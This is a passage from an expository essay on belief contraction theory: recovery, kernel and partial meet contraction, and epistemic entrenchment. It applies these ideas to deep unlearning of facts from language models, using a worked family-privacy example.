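Makinson replied in 1997 that these examples rely on information missing from a belief set. The reader believed in the son only because of the book, so we expect her to stay neutral about him. But a belief set is only a set of sentences, with no record of which belief rests on which. Makinson argued, as Fermé reports, that recovery is acceptable for such a "naked" theory and that counterexamples arise only when contraction uses the notion that one thing is "believed only because of" another.

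We can test this by writing the reason into the belief set. Let *b* be "the book is a work of history", and suppose that the reader believes *b* as well as the facts about the children. Adding *b* doesn't help if she still contracts by "Cleopatra had a child", since the proof above applies to every belief set. But her friend told her only about the book, not about Cleopatra's children. If she contracts by *b* instead, recovery requires her only to keep sentences of the form "if the book is a work of history, then …". She can treat as possible every world in which the book is a novel, including those in which Cleopatra had only a son, only a daughter or no children. If she then hears that there was a child, she has no view about whether it was a son or a daughter. And if the friend was wrong about the book, she can add *b* back and believe in both children again, as she should.

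Makinson has a good answer to the Cleopatra example. Glaister (2000) defends the postulate along similar lines in *Recovery Recovered*, arguing that the counterexamples misidentify the beliefs people are giving up. Someone who says she no longer believes Cleopatra had a child usually means to drop more than that one sentence, and the context determines how much more. In a review of the paper, Makinson suggests that the two defenses may have common ground, since dropping a belief may be understood to include dropping whatever depends on it.

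Arisaka's *Latent Belief Theory and Belief Dependencies* (2015) supports part of Makinson's diagnosis by showing that recovery can fail once a theory represents which beliefs depend on others. Arisaka keeps belief sets closed under consequence but adds latent beliefs, which become visible when other beliefs trigger them and may stay visible only while those beliefs remain. The resulting theory does not have the recovery property.

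Hansson replied that human beliefs always come with reasons, so it is difficult or impossible to find an example where the reasons are missing and we still have intuitions. If recovery has no intuitive counterexamples for naked theories, it has no confirming examples either. In *Recovery and epistemic residue* (1999) he concluded that recovery is defensible as a by-product of simplifying the theory for clarity, but that a perfectly rational agent need not satisfy it. We should expect such an agent to keep some remnants of rejected beliefs, but not always enough to restore everything.

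Levi went further and denied that recovery is acceptable even for naked belief sets. In *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition*, he again argues that a larger belief set need not be worth more. In the coin example, the agent keeps the sentence "if anyone tossed the coin, it landed heads" after a contraction that opens only the possibility of no toss, but loses it if the contraction also opens the possibility of tails. The first belief set is larger, but it is hard to see what an inquirer gains from that sentence once she has given up the toss. This judgment depends on what we know about coins, not on how she came to believe in heads. A defender of recovery could answer that the naked set leaves out both.

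Makinson's defense settles less for unlearning than it does for the Cleopatra example. It redirects the contraction from the fact to the ground for believing it, but a removal request normally names the fact. The company's records are reliable, and Camila doesn't claim otherwise. She wants the company to stop holding something true. Glaister's version is more useful here because it implies that a request to forget Camila's children should also cover "if Camila has a child, Wyatt is her child". But someone then has to specify the extra sentences and find an operation that removes them.

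### Core-retainment

An obvious remedy is to replace recovery with a weaker condition that still prevents needless loss. Hansson (1991), in *Belief contraction without recovery*, proposed *core-retainment*, which permits the removal of *q* only if *q* helps K imply *p*. Precisely, if *q* is in K but not in K ÷ *p*, there must be a set K′ ⊆ K that does not entail *p* but would if we added *q*. This condition does not explicitly require beliefs to be restored, and it seems like common sense.

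Surprisingly, core-retainment implies recovery on belief sets. Suppose that *q* is in K. Core-retainment permits the removal of *p* → *q* only if some set K′ does not entail *p* but would entail it once we added *p* → *q*. Such a K′ would entail (*p* → *q*) → *p*, and hence *p* itself, so there is no such set. The conditional therefore never helps to derive *p*, and because core-retainment protects every sentence that doesn't help, it protects all the residues.

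Fermé and colleagues list two other replacements, relevance and disjunctive elimination, which fail in the same way because both are equivalent to recovery given the other basic postulates. Relevance is a stricter form of core-retainment in which K′ must also include everything that survives the contraction. Disjunctive elimination permits the loss of *q* only if K ÷ *p* does not entail "*p* or *q*". *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) also derives recovery from relevance in a nonclassical logic, where a contradiction does not entail everything, and refers to the "pertinacity" of recovery.

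The residue survives all of these conditions because they allow a belief to be removed only if it contributes to the target. The problem with "if Camila has a child, Wyatt is her child" is that the reasoner believes it only because she believed that Wyatt is Camila's child, which she no longer believes. André Fuhrmann proposed a *filtering condition*, under which, if we retract *q* to stop the derivation of *p*, the result should contain nothing that was there "just because" *q* was. But to apply this condition we have to know which beliefs were there just because of *q*, and a belief set does not record this.

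### Withdrawals without recovery

If no such weaker rule works, one can drop recovery and try to construct a good withdrawal directly. Levi did this by choosing from a wider range of options than the remainders, and Hansson and Olsson (1995), in *Levi Contractions and AGM Contractions*, concluded that the result is well behaved. But without a measure of informational value, Levi's framework excludes very little. As Fermé states their theorem, Hansson and Olsson proved that the operations obtainable without such a measure are exactly those that satisfy the other five basic postulates and leave K unchanged when the target is a logical truth. These still include the operation that keeps only the logical truths, so all the protection against needless loss has to come from the measure of value.

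Fermé's own proposal starts from an ordinary AGM contraction and removes one residue from the result. Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change: Contraction without Recovery*, defines a *semi-contraction* in three steps. First, contract by *p*. Next, choose one of the lost beliefs, *y*, and separately contract the original K by the residue *p* → *y*. Finally, keep only what survives both contractions:

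(K ÷ *p*) ∩ (K ÷ (*p* → *y*))

A single contraction by "*p*, or if *p* then *y*" could not do the same thing, because that sentence is a logical truth. Semi-contraction satisfies the other five postulates but violates recovery unless *p* logically implies *y*.

In the Cleopatra example, *p* is "Cleopatra had a child" and *y* is "she had a son and a daughter". The first contraction allows the world in which she had no children. The second has to allow at least one world in which she had exactly one child, so that a reader who then learns that Cleopatra had a child doesn't have to believe she had both. If the second contraction allows the world with only a son but not the one with only a daughter, the reader will still be certain that Cleopatra had a son. To leave the reader neutral between a son and a daughter, the underlying contraction has to treat the two cases equally.

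Semi-contraction satisfies a weaker condition that Fermé calls *proxy recovery*. Whenever a removal changes anything, adding back some single lost belief would restore everything, but that belief need not be the target. In the example, the reader regains her beliefs about both children if someone tells her that Cleopatra had both. This is much better for privacy, because the person who wants the details must now supply them. However, somebody has to choose *y*. Fermé says that this choice represents the structure of reasons Makinson had in mind, so the choice supplies the information missing from the belief set.

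Fermé and colleagues replaced recovery in 2024 with a postulate they call *recuperation*. If removing some other belief *q* would leave *p* in place, then K ÷ *p* and K ÷ *q* together must entail everything in K. Undoing the removal of *p* may therefore require adding back more than *p*, but whatever is added must be among the beliefs that survive some other removal. A *recuperative withdrawal* satisfies recuperation, the five undisputed postulates, and a rule for conjunctions. Under that rule, if removing "*p* and *q*" also removes *p*, the result must be the same as that of removing *p*.

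These operations are provably the same as *ring withdrawals*, which are easier to picture. Possible worlds lie in rings around those the reasoner now considers possible, with less plausible worlds further out. Removing *p* involves the nearest ring that contains a world where *p* is false. AGM contraction adds only that ring's worlds where *p* is false to those the reasoner considers possible, whereas ring withdrawal adds the whole ring. Ring withdrawal therefore keeps no more beliefs than AGM contraction. It keeps at least as many as severe withdrawal, a more drastic operation that also adds all the nearer rings. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz had suggested that a reasonable contraction should lie between AGM contraction and severe withdrawal.

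The ring withdrawal gives the right answer in the Cleopatra example only for some rankings. If the reader finds a son only, a daughter only and no children equally plausible, all three worlds share a ring. The withdrawal makes them all possible, and later news of a child leaves her undecided between a son, a daughter and both. But if one child seems more plausible to her than none, perhaps because it is closer to what she used to believe, the worlds with one child are in a nearer ring, which the withdrawal skips. It then adds only the world with no children, as AGM contraction does, and the news of a child restores her belief in both a son and a daughter.

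Ring withdrawals can also remove too much. Suppose a system holds two unrelated facts, Camila's address and her blood type, and the nearest worlds in which either is false lie in the same ring. Withdrawing the address makes the system treat every world in that ring as possible, including worlds in which her blood type is different, so it loses both facts. An AGM contraction could have kept the blood type.

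### Removals that free other beliefs

In *Belief Liberation (and Retraction)*, Booth, Chopra and colleagues (2005) give up inclusion as well as recovery. They argue that one belief may be all that prevents a reasoner from holding another, so removing the first should allow the reasoner to hold the second.

In one of their models the reasoner keeps a list of everything it has heard, in order of arrival. To form its beliefs, it starts with the latest item and works backward, accepting each sentence that is consistent with those it has already accepted. To remove *p*, it goes through the list again and accepts each sentence that does not, with the others accepted so far, entail *p*. Suppose that it heard, in this order:

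1. Cleopatra had neither a son nor a daughter.
2. Cleopatra had a son.
3. If Cleopatra had a son, she had a daughter.

Working backward, the reasoner accepts the third and second sentences and rejects the first, so it believes that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter. After removing "Cleopatra had a son", the reasoner accepts the third sentence, skips the second, and accepts the first, which no longer conflicts with anything. It then believes that Cleopatra had neither a son nor a daughter.

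This is a plausible account of what happens when someone discredits a recent report and an older one becomes credible again, but it can be dangerous as a response to a removal request. Suppose a system was first told that Camila was guilty of fraud and later that she was not. If she asks it to forget the later statement, perhaps because she wants the whole affair forgotten, the system will go back to believing she is guilty, whereas a contraction would have left it with no view. Anyone who removes a correction from this kind of store also needs to remove the error it corrected.

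The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which Hansson revised in July 2026, says it is "still an open issue" whether there is a plausible contraction for belief sets that does not satisfy recovery. Hansson suspected in 1991 that there might be none. He suggested giving up closure and working with belief bases, where a sentence like "if Camila has a child, Wyatt is her child" is included only if someone added it.

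## Finite stores of facts: which supports must go

With a finite belief base, we can list every way in which the target follows and then break each of them. Hansson developed this idea into a method in *Kernel contraction* (1994). A *kernel* of the target is a smallest set of beliefs that entails it, so dropping any member breaks the entailment. The family's five facts contain four kernels of *t* (Camila's child is Wyatt):

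- {*t*}, the target itself
- {*m*}, because Wyatt's mother is Camila
- {*h*, *f*}, because Camila's husband is Wyatt's father
- {*h*, *c*}, because Camila's husband has Wyatt as his child

The set {*m*, *f*} also entails *t*, but it is not a kernel, because *m* alone entails *t*. If someone deletes only *t*, the four remaining facts are all *supporting facts*, meaning retained facts that belong to some kernel. If the store included Camila's birthplace, that fact would belong to no kernel, and removing *t* would give no reason to change it.

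An *incision function* chooses which beliefs to drop. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (Booth, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) requires it to choose only members of kernels, and at least one member of every non-empty kernel. The only kernel for a logical truth is the empty set, which has no member to choose. *Kernel contraction* removes the chosen beliefs and keeps the rest of the base.

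In the family example, *t* and *m* have to go in any case. The other two kernels share *h*, so we can break both by dropping either *h* or the pair *f* and *c*. There are therefore two minimal removals:

- {*t*, *m*, *h*}, which leaves {*f*, *c*}
- {*t*, *m*, *f*, *c*}, which leaves {*h*}

The two removals leave the two remainders of the family base, which have no member in common. Both removals are minimal by inclusion, because putting back any one removed fact would make *t* derivable again. One removes three facts and the other four, but neither set of removed facts contains the other, so they cannot be ranked by inclusion.

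Engineers who maintain ontologies (formal vocabularies with rules relating their terms) use the same method to remove an unwanted conclusion. They call a kernel a "justification" and a choice from every kernel a "hitting set". According to *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018), any hitting set that the paper's algorithm chooses gives an optimal repair by deletion, and the algorithm can produce every such repair.

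### Incisions that remove too much

An incision function doesn't have to be economical. In the family example it can produce five different results:

| Removed | Left | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| *t*, *m*, *h* | *f*, *c* | yes |
| *t*, *m*, *f*, *c* | *h* | yes |
| *t*, *m*, *h*, *f* | *c* | no |
| *t*, *m*, *h*, *c* | *f* | no |
| all five | nothing | no |

In the third row, dropping the marriage has already broken both kernels that contain it, so dropping *f* as well achieves nothing. Core-retainment still permits this, because it requires only that *f* help some part of the base to entail *t*, which *f* does when *h* is present. Relevance forbids it, because the set that *f* helps must also include everything that survived the removal. Here *c* survived, and any set containing both *c* and *h* already entails *t* without *f*.

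The fourth row has a different fault. It drops *c* but keeps *f*, which implies *c*, so anyone who knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier can restore *c*. Hansson's *saturated* kernel contraction corrects this by putting back every original belief that still follows from what is left. This turns {*f*} into {*f*, *c*} but leaves {*c*} unchanged, because the four rules do not derive *f* from *c*.

On belief sets, relevance and core-retainment both amount to recovery, but on bases they define two different kinds of contraction. Hansson proved that the partial meet contractions of a base are exactly the operations that satisfy success, inclusion, relevance and a condition called *uniformity*. Replacing relevance with core-retainment gives exactly the kernel contractions. Every partial meet contraction is therefore a kernel contraction, but the third and fourth rows show that not every kernel contraction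 is a partial meet contraction.

Uniformity requires the same result for two targets if exactly the same parts of the base entail them. Suppose Camila asks a company to forget that she has any children, and the company holds only the family's five facts. Any part of this base that entails that she has a child also entails that Wyatt is her child, and vice versa. Her request must therefore have the same result as a request to forget that Wyatt is her child. The results could differ if the company also knew about a daughter.

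Booth and colleagues prove that the possible results of kernel contraction are exactly the sets between the intersection of all the remainders and some single remainder. In the family example, these are the subsets of {*f*, *c*} and of {*h*}, which give the five rows of the table. They take this as evidence that kernel contraction is the more appropriate method for bases, since a seemingly different construction produces the same operations. The theorem shows that kernel contractions form a natural class, but it gives no reason to remove the fact about Wyatt's father once the marriage has been removed. Someone who wants to lose as little as possible should still insist on relevance.

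### Deep unlearning is a contraction of a belief base

Wu and colleagues define deep unlearning for stores of this kind. They represent a fact as two objects and a relation, as in (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), and a rule as a statement that certain facts together imply another. Let B be the facts a model holds before unlearning and R the set of rules. The *deductive closure* Ω(B, R) is the smallest set that contains B and every fact that follows from its members by the rules in R. Suppose a method aimed at *t* removes a set of facts U.

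- The method *deeply unlearns* *t* if *t* ∉ Ω(B \ U, R), where B \ U is what remains of B without U.
- U is a *minimal deep unlearning set* if this holds for U but fails for every smaller set U′ ⊂ U.

To find such sets, Wu and colleagues first generate a removal list that is long enough and then prune it. The first stage works as follows:

1. Put the target on the list.
2. Pick a fact on the list at random and find every application of a rule that would derive it.
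3. For each application that has none of its premises on the list, add one premise at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fact on the list has had its turn.

The fourth step matters because a removed fact can be derivable. For example, a list that includes *c* must also include *f*, or the rule *f* → *c* would bring *c* back. The pruning stage then goes through the list in random order and restores each fact if doing so leaves the target underivable.

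Suppose the first stage adds *m*, then *f* to block the rule *h* ∧ *f* → *t*, and then *h* to block *h* ∧ *c* → *t*. The list {*t*, *m*, *f*, *h*} includes enough to block every derivation of *t*, but it is the wasteful removal from the third row of the table. Pruning puts *f* back, because *f* no longer helps derive *t* once the marriage is gone, and the result is {*t*, *m*, *h*}. If the first stage had picked *c* instead of *h*, the result would have been {*t*, *m*, *f*, *c*}.

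Pruning only needs to test facts one at a time. If restoring a single fact makes the target derivable, restoring it along with others will too, because adding premises never removes a conclusion.

Different random choices lead to different minimal sets. For more than half of the targets in Wu and colleagues' fictitious families, the algorithm found between 6 and 17 such sets. It needs a complete list of facts and rules, which they had because they invented the families. Nobody has such a list for a language model trained on ordinary text, and Wu and colleagues leave the case of unknown facts or rules to future work.

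We can relate Wu and colleagues' definition to belief contraction, though they do not do so themselves. Let X = B \ U be the facts that stay.

1. Removing less means keeping more. The condition that every set smaller than U fails is therefore the condition that every subset of B larger than X lets the rules derive *t*.
2. So U is a minimal deep unlearning set exactly when the rules cannot derive *t* from X but can derive it from every larger subset of B. This is the definition of a remainder, provided that the rules derive *t* exactly when *t* follows logically.
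3. Whatever the rules derive does follow logically. Conversely, suppose that they cannot derive *t* from X. Consider a possible world in which the facts in Ω(X, R) are true and all other facts are false. Every fact in X and every rule is true in this world, but *t* is false. So *t* does not follow from X and the rules.

A minimal deep unlearning set is thus exactly what we remove from B to leave a remainder. A method that always removed such a set would perform maxichoice contraction on a belief base with fixed rules. The usual objection to maxichoice doesn't apply here, because it relies on sentences such as "*a* or *c*", and a list of plain facts contains none.

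But a minimal removal has a weakness that matters more for unlearning. Because a remainder is as large as possible, restoring any one of the removed facts also restores the target. After the removal of {*t*, *m*, *h*}, the model still contains the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier. Anyone who has seen a wedding announcement can supply the marriage and work out that Wyatt is Camila's child. If *f* and *c* had been removed as well, the announcement alone would not be enough. Full meet contraction is therefore safer here against a questioner who brings one fact of his own, although it looks very wasteful as a way to change one's mind.

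### What returns when the target returns

Recovery fails for the family base. Removing {*t*, *m*, *h*} and then adding *t* back gives {*t*, *f*, *c*}. None of the four rules derives the marriage, or that Wyatt's mother is Camila, from these facts.

The family's store contains only atomic facts, meaning facts without "if", "or" or "not", so it can't contain the residue that would restore the marriage in a closed belief set. Relevance doesn't add this residue, because it protects only beliefs already in the base.

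This solves the problem of the neighbor who sees a child seat in Camila's car. The neighbor can tell the company's system that Camila has a child, but the system has kept nothing from which it could infer the child's name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Levi's coin. If "someone tossed the coin" and "it landed heads" are separate entries in a base, removing the first also removes the second, and adding the first back does not restore the second.

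Fixed rules can still restore a removed fact. If R also included the rule that a woman whose child is Wyatt is his mother, then adding *t* would restore *m*. This is not much of a leak, since a questioner who knows *t* could apply that rule without the system's help.

We can also turn a base contraction into an operation on belief sets by closing the result under consequence. The family's belief set would then shrink to Cn({*f*, *c*}). The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such operations *base-generated* and lists the postulates that characterize those generated by partial meet contraction on a finite base. These postulates include the five undisputed AGM postulates but not recovery, so the operations are withdrawals. Unlike Levi's withdrawals, they don't require a measure of informational value, but we must specify which beliefs the reasoner holds in their own right.

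### Beliefs held only because of the target

The steel example shows how much this information can matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Abe's base contains *p* (the Liberals will support the subsidy) and *q* (Smith will vote for it). Bob's base contains *p* and *p* ↔ *q* (Smith will vote for it if and only if the Liberals support it). Their belief sets are identical, but when both learn that the Liberals will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob concludes that she won't.

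If Abe and Bob merely stop believing *p*, Abe keeps his opinion about Smith, but Bob loses his because he held it only as a consequence of *p*. A theory of belief sets can reproduce this difference by giving the two men different selection functions. In a theory of belief bases, the difference is already present in the contents of their bases.

A belief set can keep a belief after losing its only ground. Suppose that Camila's mother is Rosa, and that a rule makes the mother of a child's parent the child's grandmother. Together with *t*, these entail that Wyatt's grandmother is Rosa. If nobody entered that as a separate fact, a base drops it along with *t* because it was only derived. In a closed belief set, it has the same status as any other member. It doesn't entail *t*, even together with the fact about Camila's mother, because Rosa may have other children. A contraction of the belief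 set may therefore keep both, which narrows Wyatt's parents down to Rosa's children and their partners. Fuhrmann's filtering condition was meant to exclude such leftovers, and a base has the information needed to apply it.

Telling which of a language model's beliefs are merely derived is much harder. The model may have read that Rosa is Wyatt's grandmother, or it may work this out when asked, and we can't tell which from a correct answer. If the model read it, the belief can outlast the removal of *t*. Deep unlearning allows this because the belief belongs to no kernel of *t*. Wu and colleagues' definition covers facts from which the target follows, but not facts that follow from the target. Anyone who wants those removed too must add them as targets.

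### Dropping whole entries

The result of contracting a base also depends on how its facts are divided into entries. If one entry reads "Camila is Wyatt's mother and works as a pilot", a base contraction that gives up the first half has to drop the whole entry, including Camila's job. Storing the two facts as separate entries would have avoided this loss.

In *Belief Base Contraction by Cutting Connections*, Lynn and Delgrande propose editing entries instead of deleting them. Their method tags each occurrence of an elementary sentence in the base separately, finds the occurrences that the unwanted conclusion depends on, and replaces enough of them with "true" to block it. For example, "Camila is Wyatt's mother and works as a pilot" becomes "true, and Camila works as a pilot", which keeps the fact about her job. The rest of the base keeps its original form, which Lynn and Delgrande consider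 important for practical use.

Weakening entries can preserve more than deleting them, but there may be no best result. *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* proves this with an endless chain of consequences. Suppose the store contains the fact that Wyatt is a Ross, and rules that every Ross has a parent who is a Ross and that anyone with such a parent is a Ross. If we have to give up that Wyatt is a Ross, we could still keep the weaker facts that he has a parent, a grandparent, a great-grandparent and so on, since none of these makes him a Ross. But a finite store has to stop at some generation, and it could always have kept one more. If we only delete whole entries, an optimal repair always exists.

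### Several targets at once

Removal requests seldom concern a single sentence, and the theory distinguishes two ways to contract by a set of targets. *Package contraction* removes all of them, so that what remains entails none of them. *Choice contraction* only has to remove at least one. Privacy requests normally require package contraction. Choice contraction may be enough for a dangerous procedure whose steps are harmless separately, because a model that lacks one essential step can no longer supply the whole procedure.

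In *Multiple Kernel Contraction*, Fermé, Saez and Sanz (2003) extend kernels to both cases. A package kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that entails at least one of the targets. They point out that collecting the kernels of each target doesn't give the package kernels, because a kernel of one target may contain a smaller kernel of another.

In the family example, suppose Camila wants *t* removed and Xavier wants *c* removed, so that neither parent's link to Wyatt remains. The set {*h*, *f*} is a kernel of *t*, but it is not a package kernel because *f* alone entails *c*. The package kernels are {*t*}, {*m*}, {*f*} and {*c*}. Each has only one member, so all four facts must be removed, and the marriage stays.

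Handling the requests one at a time can remove more facts than handling them together. If the company deals with Camila's request first, it may choose to remove {*t*, *m*, *h*} and keep {*f*, *c*}. Xavier's request then removes both of these, and nothing is left. The company didn't need to remove the marriage, *h*, because Xavier's request removes *f* and *c* anyway. In the opposite order, Xavier's request removes *f* and *c*, Camila's removes *t* and *m*, and the marriage survives. A company that receives removal requests every day would therefore do better to process them in batches, or to reconsider its earlier choices when a new request arrives.

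### When the rules are beliefs too

Each of the four family rules is a *Horn clause*, a rule with one or more atomic premises joined by "and" and a single atomic conclusion. Databases and logic programs often use such rules because a computer can apply them quickly. Delgrande's *Horn Clause Belief Change* studies belief sets closed under Horn logic, which cannot express "or" between facts. These sets contain rules as well as facts, and a contraction can remove either.

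Delgrande shows that recovery fails in this setting and argues that maxichoice is the right form of contraction, because the excess opinions it causes in classical logic do not arise. But the family's store is protected from unwanted residues because it is a finite list of facts, not because its logic is weak. "If Camila's child is Wyatt, then Camila's husband is Xavier" is a Horn clause, so a Horn-closed belief set that contains the marriage also contains this conditional. Every remainder keeps it, since a rule with *t* as its premise cannot help to derive *t*. Adding *t* back would therefore restore the marriage, just as in classical logic.

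Recovery fails in Delgrande's main example because the target is a rule. Suppose someone believes that if Ann is a nurse, she is vaccinated, and then gives up the weaker claim that if Ann is a nurse and works nights, she is vaccinated. They must also give up the original belief, because it entails the weaker claim. Accepting the weaker claim again need not restore the belief that Ann is vaccinated if she is a nurse who works days. In classical logic they would have kept "if Ann is a nurse, she is vaccinated or works nights", which would restore the original belief, but Horn logic cannot express that sentence.

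Delgrande also gives an example with atomic facts, in which someone who believes *a*, *b* and *c* gives up *a* and keeps only *b* and its consequences. This is not a maxichoice contraction, because keeping *c* as well would not have brought back *a*.

Booth and colleagues disagree about maxichoice, which they consider too restrictive. Suppose that a reasoner believes the rules *p* → *q* and *q* → *r* and has to give up *p* → *r*. Maxichoice can keep *p* → *q*, or it can keep *q* → *r* and weaken the first rule to *p* ∧ *r* → *q*. They argue that the reasoner should also be allowed to weaken both rules, keeping only *p* ∧ *r* → *q* and *p* ∧ *q* → *r*. No partial meet contraction gives this result, but kernel contraction does. They add that even kernel contraction cannot keep *q* → *r* without *p* ∧ *r* → *q*, although that would be reasonable for someone who thinks of the rules as arrows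 in a diagram and erases some of them.

For unlearning, it is more useful to know that the theorems about bases require much less of a logic than AGM contraction does. A contraction that satisfies all six AGM postulates exists for every belief set only if the logic meets a condition called decomposability, and Horn logic does not. Booth and colleagues report that the theorems about bases hold whenever adding premises never removes a conclusion and whatever follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them. The rules of Wu and colleagues meet both conditions, so Hansson's results apply to them directly.

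### How hard it is to find a removal

Checking whether a removal has worked is easy when the facts and rules are known. A program applies the rules to the retained facts until no new facts follow, then looks for the target.

Finding a minimal removal is not much harder. We can start with an empty store and consider the original facts one at a time, adding each one unless the store would then entail the target. For 700 facts this takes 700 checks, and the result is always a remainder.

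Finding a removal with the fewest facts is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves all large cases in a reasonable time. This follows from a classic NP-hard problem: given a network of points joined by lines, find the smallest group of points that touches every line. Any such network can be turned into a removal problem by treating each point as a fact and each line as a rule by which the facts at its two ends imply the target. A smallest group of points that touches every line is then a smallest set of supporting facts to remove. In the family's network, lines join *h* to *f* and *h* to *c*, and the single point *h* touches both. Some special cases are easier. For example, when the target follows only from a chain of links between two points, the smallest removal is a minimum cut of the network.

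Listing all the remainders and picking the best one is impractical for large stores. If thirty separate pairs of facts each entail the target, there are only thirty kernels, but we can break each pair by removing either fact, so there are more than a billion remainders. Wu and colleagues face a related difficulty in scoring an unlearning method, which requires finding the minimal set that the method came closest to removing in full. They note that this can be NP-hard, so they compare the method with a random sample of minimal sets instead.

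The quick procedure avoids the search, but its result depends on the order in which it processes the facts. Between the marriage and Xavier's fatherhood, it keeps whichever it reaches first and removes the other, so someone has to decide which should come first.

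## Entrenchment: choosing which support to give up

To forget that Wyatt is Camila's child, a system has to give up *m* (Wyatt's mother is Camila) and either the marriage, *h*, or both sentences about Xavier's fatherhood, *f* and *c*. Logic gives no reason to prefer either option. Gärdenfors proposed choosing by *epistemic entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the reasoner would give them up.

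### Gärdenfors's postulates

Write *p* ≤ *q* for "*p* is at most as entrenched as *q*", and *p* < *q* for "*p* is less entrenched than *q*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five postulates:

- *Transitivity*: if *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *r*, then *p* ≤ *r*.
- *Dominance*: if *p* entails *q*, then *p* ≤ *q*.
- *Conjunctiveness*: *p* ≤ *p* ∧ *q* or *q* ≤ *p* ∧ *q*.
- *Minimality*: if K is consistent, then *p* ∉ K exactly when *p* ≤ *q* for every *q*. Sentences that the reasoner does not believe share the bottom rank.
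- *Maximality*: if *q* ≤ *p* for every *q*, then *p* is a logical truth. Nothing else reaches the top rank.

Dominance ranks *q* at least as high as any belief that entails it, even though the stronger belief is usually more informative. Nobody can give up *q* and keep a belief that entails it, so *q* cannot be easier to remove than that belief. For example, *m* entails *t*, so *t* must rank at least as high as *m*.

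Conjunctiveness reflects the fact that a reasoner can give up "*p* and *q*" by giving up just one of the two. Together with dominance, it gives a conjunction the same rank as its lower-ranked part. Entrenchment therefore differs from probability, which can be lower for a conjunction than for either part. For example, two fair coins each have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the probability that both do is 1/4.

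The first three postulates also make any two sentences comparable. Conjunctiveness means that at least one of *p* and *q* ranks no higher than "*p* and *q*", and dominance means that "*p* and *q*" ranks no higher than either of them. By transitivity, *p* ≤ *q* or *q* ≤ *p*.

The ranking determines a contraction by this rule:

*q* ∈ K ÷ *p* if and only if *q* ∈ K and either *p* < *p* ∨ *q* or *p* ∈ Cn(∅)

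It is not obvious why the rule compares *p* with "*p* or *q*" instead of with *q*. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, find it hard to understand, and point out that the original argument for it depends on recovery. If we grant recovery, the reason is fairly short:

1. The target *p* is equivalent to the conjunction of "*p* or *q*" and "*p* or not-*q*". Removing *p* means giving up at least one of these, and *p* has the rank of the lower one.
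2. If "*p* or *q*" ranks above *p*, then "*p* or not-*q*" must be the lower one. The reasoner drops it and keeps "*p* or *q*".
3. By recovery, she also keeps "if *p*, then *q*".
4. Those two sentences together entail *q*, so she keeps *q*.

If "*p* or *q*" ranks no higher than *p*, it also ranks no higher than "*p* or not *q*", so she drops it. She then has to drop *q* as well, because *q* entails "*p* or *q*".

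In the steel example, "*p* or *q*" is false only if the Liberals oppose the subsidy and Smith votes against it. Someone who thinks Smith makes up her own mind finds that combination less plausible than Smith voting for the subsidy without her party. For that person, "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p*, so the belief about Smith's vote survives. In the rings of possible worlds, a belief is more entrenched the further out we have to go to find a world where it is false.

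### What the ranking adds

In partial meet contraction, the selection function can favor one remainder for one target and a quite different kind for the next. It is *relational* if a single relation compares the remainders and the function always selects those at least as good as all the others. If that relation is also transitive, the contraction is *transitively relational*. The contractions that come from an entrenchment ranking are exactly the transitively relational partial meet contractions. They are also exactly the operations that satisfy the six basic AGM postulates and two more about conjunctions:

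- *Conjunctive overlap*: (K ÷ *p*) ∩ (K ÷ *q*) ⊆ K ÷ (*p* ∧ *q*). A belief that survives the removal of *p* and also survives the removal of *q* survives the removal of "*p* and *q*".
- *Conjunctive inclusion*: if *p* ∉ K ÷ (*p* ∧ *q*), then K ÷ (*p* ∧ *q*) ⊆ K ÷ *p*. If removing the conjunction already costs *p*, then removing *p* alone costs nothing more.

We can also infer the ranking from a reasoner's choices. If she gives up *p* when she has to give up "*p* and *q*", then *p* ≤ *q*. So the postulates require her to choose consistently from one target to the next, but they don't determine whether she should forget the marriage or the father.

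### Safe contraction

In 1985, Alchourrón and Makinson proposed using a ranking more directly. Their *safe contraction* drops the lowest-ranked members of each kernel, meaning those with nothing ranked below them in the same kernel. Hansson's kernel contraction generalizes this by allowing any choice from each kernel. The ranking need not be complete, but it must not contain cycles. Every non-empty kernel then has at least one lowest member, so the removal always breaks the kernel.

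Suppose that the ranks in the family example are 0.9 for *m*, 0.8 for *h*, 0.6 for *f* and 0.5 for *c*.

| Kernel of *t* | Lowest-ranked member |
|---|---|
| {*t*} | *t* |
| {*m*} | *m* |
| {*h*, *f*} | *f* |
| {*h*, *c*} | *c* |

Safe contraction drops *t*, *m*, *f* and *c* and keeps the marriage. It drops the fact about Wyatt's mother, even though that fact has the highest rank of the four supports, because it entails the target on its own. A high rank protects a fact only if another fact in the same kernel can be dropped instead.

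These ranks are not an entrenchment ranking, because *c* ranks below *f*. One of the family's fixed rules derives *c* from *f*, so dominance requires *c* to rank at least as high. Raising *c* to 0.6 or 0.85 would satisfy dominance. At 0.6, the result would not change. At 0.85, *c* would rank above the marriage, and safe contraction would drop *f* from {*h*, *f*} and *h* from {*h*, *c*}. Only *c* would remain, which is one of the wasteful results that kernel contraction allows.

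Safe contraction also removes more when the ranking has gaps. If nobody has compared the marriage with either sentence about Xavier's fatherhood, all three count as lowest in their kernels, and the store loses all five facts.

### Where the ranks come from

Gärdenfors wanted reasoners to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and overall informational value. Someone choosing between a law of nature and a single observation should then usually keep the law. This is sensible advice for a scientist, but it hardly helps in the family example, because neither the belief about the marriage nor the belief about the fatherhood explains much.

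A system could also rank supports by confidence and give up the least certain first. This makes sense when correcting a mistake, because the least certain belief is the most likely to be wrong. But when someone requests a removal, the target and its supports may all be true, and then doubt about a fact is no reason to forget it. Confidence could still measure the loss from each removal, as in a confidence-weighted minimum cut. A company might prefer to rank facts by usefulness and keep the ones its customers ask about.

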